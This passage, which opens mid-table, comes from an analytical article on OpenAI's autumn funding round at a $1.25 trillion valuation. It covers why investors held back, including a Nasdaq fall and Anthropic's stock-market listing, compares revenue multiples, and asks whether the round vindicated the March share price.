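| $1.25 trillion pre-money with March's $730 billion pre-money | 71% |

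The first row gives the best estimate of the change in the share price, because both its figures cover the same shares, including those sold in March, apart from any that OpenAI issued between the two rounds. On that estimate, the March price of $687.69 a share would have risen to about $1,009. The last row counts new money as a gain, because it starts from the $730 billion valuation that OpenAI announced in February, which leaves out the $122 billion that investors then added. Dina made this comparison in September, writing that a valuation of $1.5 trillion would roughly double the previous one. At that valuation, shareholders would have gained about 76%.

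### Why investors held back

A fall in technology shares best explains the smaller target. The Nasdaq fell 2.9% on 30 October, the day investors had to commit, and closed 7.8% below its record of 6 October. Alphabet's shares had fallen 12% the day before. Investors were asking whether the large technology companies would earn enough from their spending on data centres. Funds could suddenly buy shares in listed AI companies for less, so they had good reason to question a private price set a week earlier.

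The stock market's fall explains the lower valuation less well. OpenAI cut its valuation by 11%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, which was more than the Nasdaq fell in the whole month, and it did so eight days before the deadline. Another likely cause was the report on 8 October that its annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, not $70 billion. With the lower revenue figure, a $1.4 trillion valuation was 28 times revenue instead of 20. Restoring the original multiple would have required a valuation of $1 trillion, but the cut only brought it down to 25 times revenue.

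Anthropic's listing probably made it harder for OpenAI to raise the last $9 billion. According to Reuters, OpenAI had wanted to finish its round before Anthropic listed because the two companies draw on similar investors, but the round was still open when Anthropic began trading on 19 November. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion, in what Kitson called the largest flotation in history. Investors could now buy publicly traded shares in a close rival with public accounts instead of OpenAI's private shares.

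According to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's listing at $1.5 trillion, after early expectations of about $2 trillion, made OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation harder to defend. The listing came after the October cuts, so it can't have caused them. The expectation of a lower Anthropic price might have contributed, since some investors already valued the company at about $1.5 trillion by early November.

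Investors were still interested in AI companies. Even the disappointing price valued Anthropic at more than 50% above its May valuation of $965 billion. The day after the debut, EconoTimes reported that the banks that ran the sale had fully used their option to buy an extra 147 million shares. Banks normally use such an option when the shares are trading above the IPO price, because otherwise they can buy them more cheaply on the market.

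The comparison with Anthropic depends on how the two companies count revenue. OpenAI was asking for a valuation of 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, while Anthropic listed at 22 times. Anthropic's multiple rises to about 30 if its revenue excludes the share its partners keep, which OpenAI's chief revenue officer had estimated at about 27%. Investors would then have been paying almost the same for a dollar of revenue at both companies, although OpenAI had an operating loss of $1.35 on each dollar and Anthropic lost only a few cents.

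OpenAI's losses alone are a weaker explanation, because they were even larger relative to revenue in the first quarter, when investors committed $122 billion. The change came on 26 October, four days before OpenAI's deadline, when Anthropic published its S-1 and gave investors official figures from a rival that was close to breaking even. Kitson reported that some investors concluded that the two companies should not be valued in the same way.

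Investors also complained about how OpenAI ran the sale. Some disliked its attempt to present the lower valuation as a benefit. New investors would have benefited, since the same money bought 12% more shares at $1.25 trillion than at $1.4 trillion. But many of the likely buyers already owned part of OpenAI, and a 1% stake would have been valued at $12.5 billion instead of $14 billion. Other investors questioned OpenAI's non-binding spending commitments and ambiguous revenue figures.

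One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. This is one person's account, and investors negotiating a price have a reason to sound unenthusiastic. In March, by contrast, individuals put in over $3 billion through banks.

OpenAI answered these doubts with figures on its growth. It told the Financial Times that annualised revenue had risen by more than 70% in the third quarter, that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled, and that nearly 100 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users were paying. The first claim is plausible because it implies annualised revenue of a little over $29 billion at the end of June, which fits second-quarter sales of $6.7 billion. But investors were mainly worried about the price and the losses, and fast growth would ease those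 worries only if costs eventually grew more slowly than sales.

### Did the autumn round vindicate the March price?

Investors who bought in March had a paper gain of about 47% by November, so the autumn round was not a down round, meaning a sale of shares below the previous price. Both cuts were to figures OpenAI had proposed, and the final valuation was slightly above the $1.2 trillion investors had first offered.

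But OpenAI did not find enough buyers at that price. It kept the price fixed and sold fewer shares, whereas a seller on a stock exchange would have to lower the price to sell more. Investors paid $11 billion for less than 1% of the company, and OpenAI would presumably have had to accept a lower price to raise the full $30 billion.

Most of the known buyers already owned part of OpenAI, so they also had a reason to support a high valuation. Of the investors that press reports named as taking part or planning to, only Founders Fund was missing from the list OpenAI published in March. The others included SoftBank, MGX, Coatue, T. Rowe Price, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. SoftBank's stake was worth about $110 billion at the March price and would be worth over $50 billion more at the autumn price, though that doesn't mean it knowingly overpaid. Purchases by existing investors are weaker evidence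 of the company's value than the same sum from investors who owned none of it, although existing investors may understand OpenAI better than outsiders do.

Revenue growth accounts for all of the increase in OpenAI's valuation. Monthly revenue rose from $2 billion in March to about $4.2 billion in September, and the ratio of valuation to annualised revenue fell from about 36 to 25. The March investors were right that sales would grow quickly, but they paid much more for each dollar of sales than investors would pay seven months later. They would have lost money if growth had been slow.

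The autumn round therefore supports the March price but doesn't prove it was right. People who bought in March would lose money only if OpenAI's share price fell more than about 32% from the autumn level. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved. If it listed at $1.1 trillion, excluding money raised in the IPO, autumn buyers would lose about 13% and March buyers would still be up more than 25%.

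Even that would be less than the $1.2 trillion that one OpenAI backer had wanted from a listing to justify the March price. The listing will be a better test of OpenAI's valuation than either private round, because people with no other ties to the company will be able to read its accounts and trade its shares.
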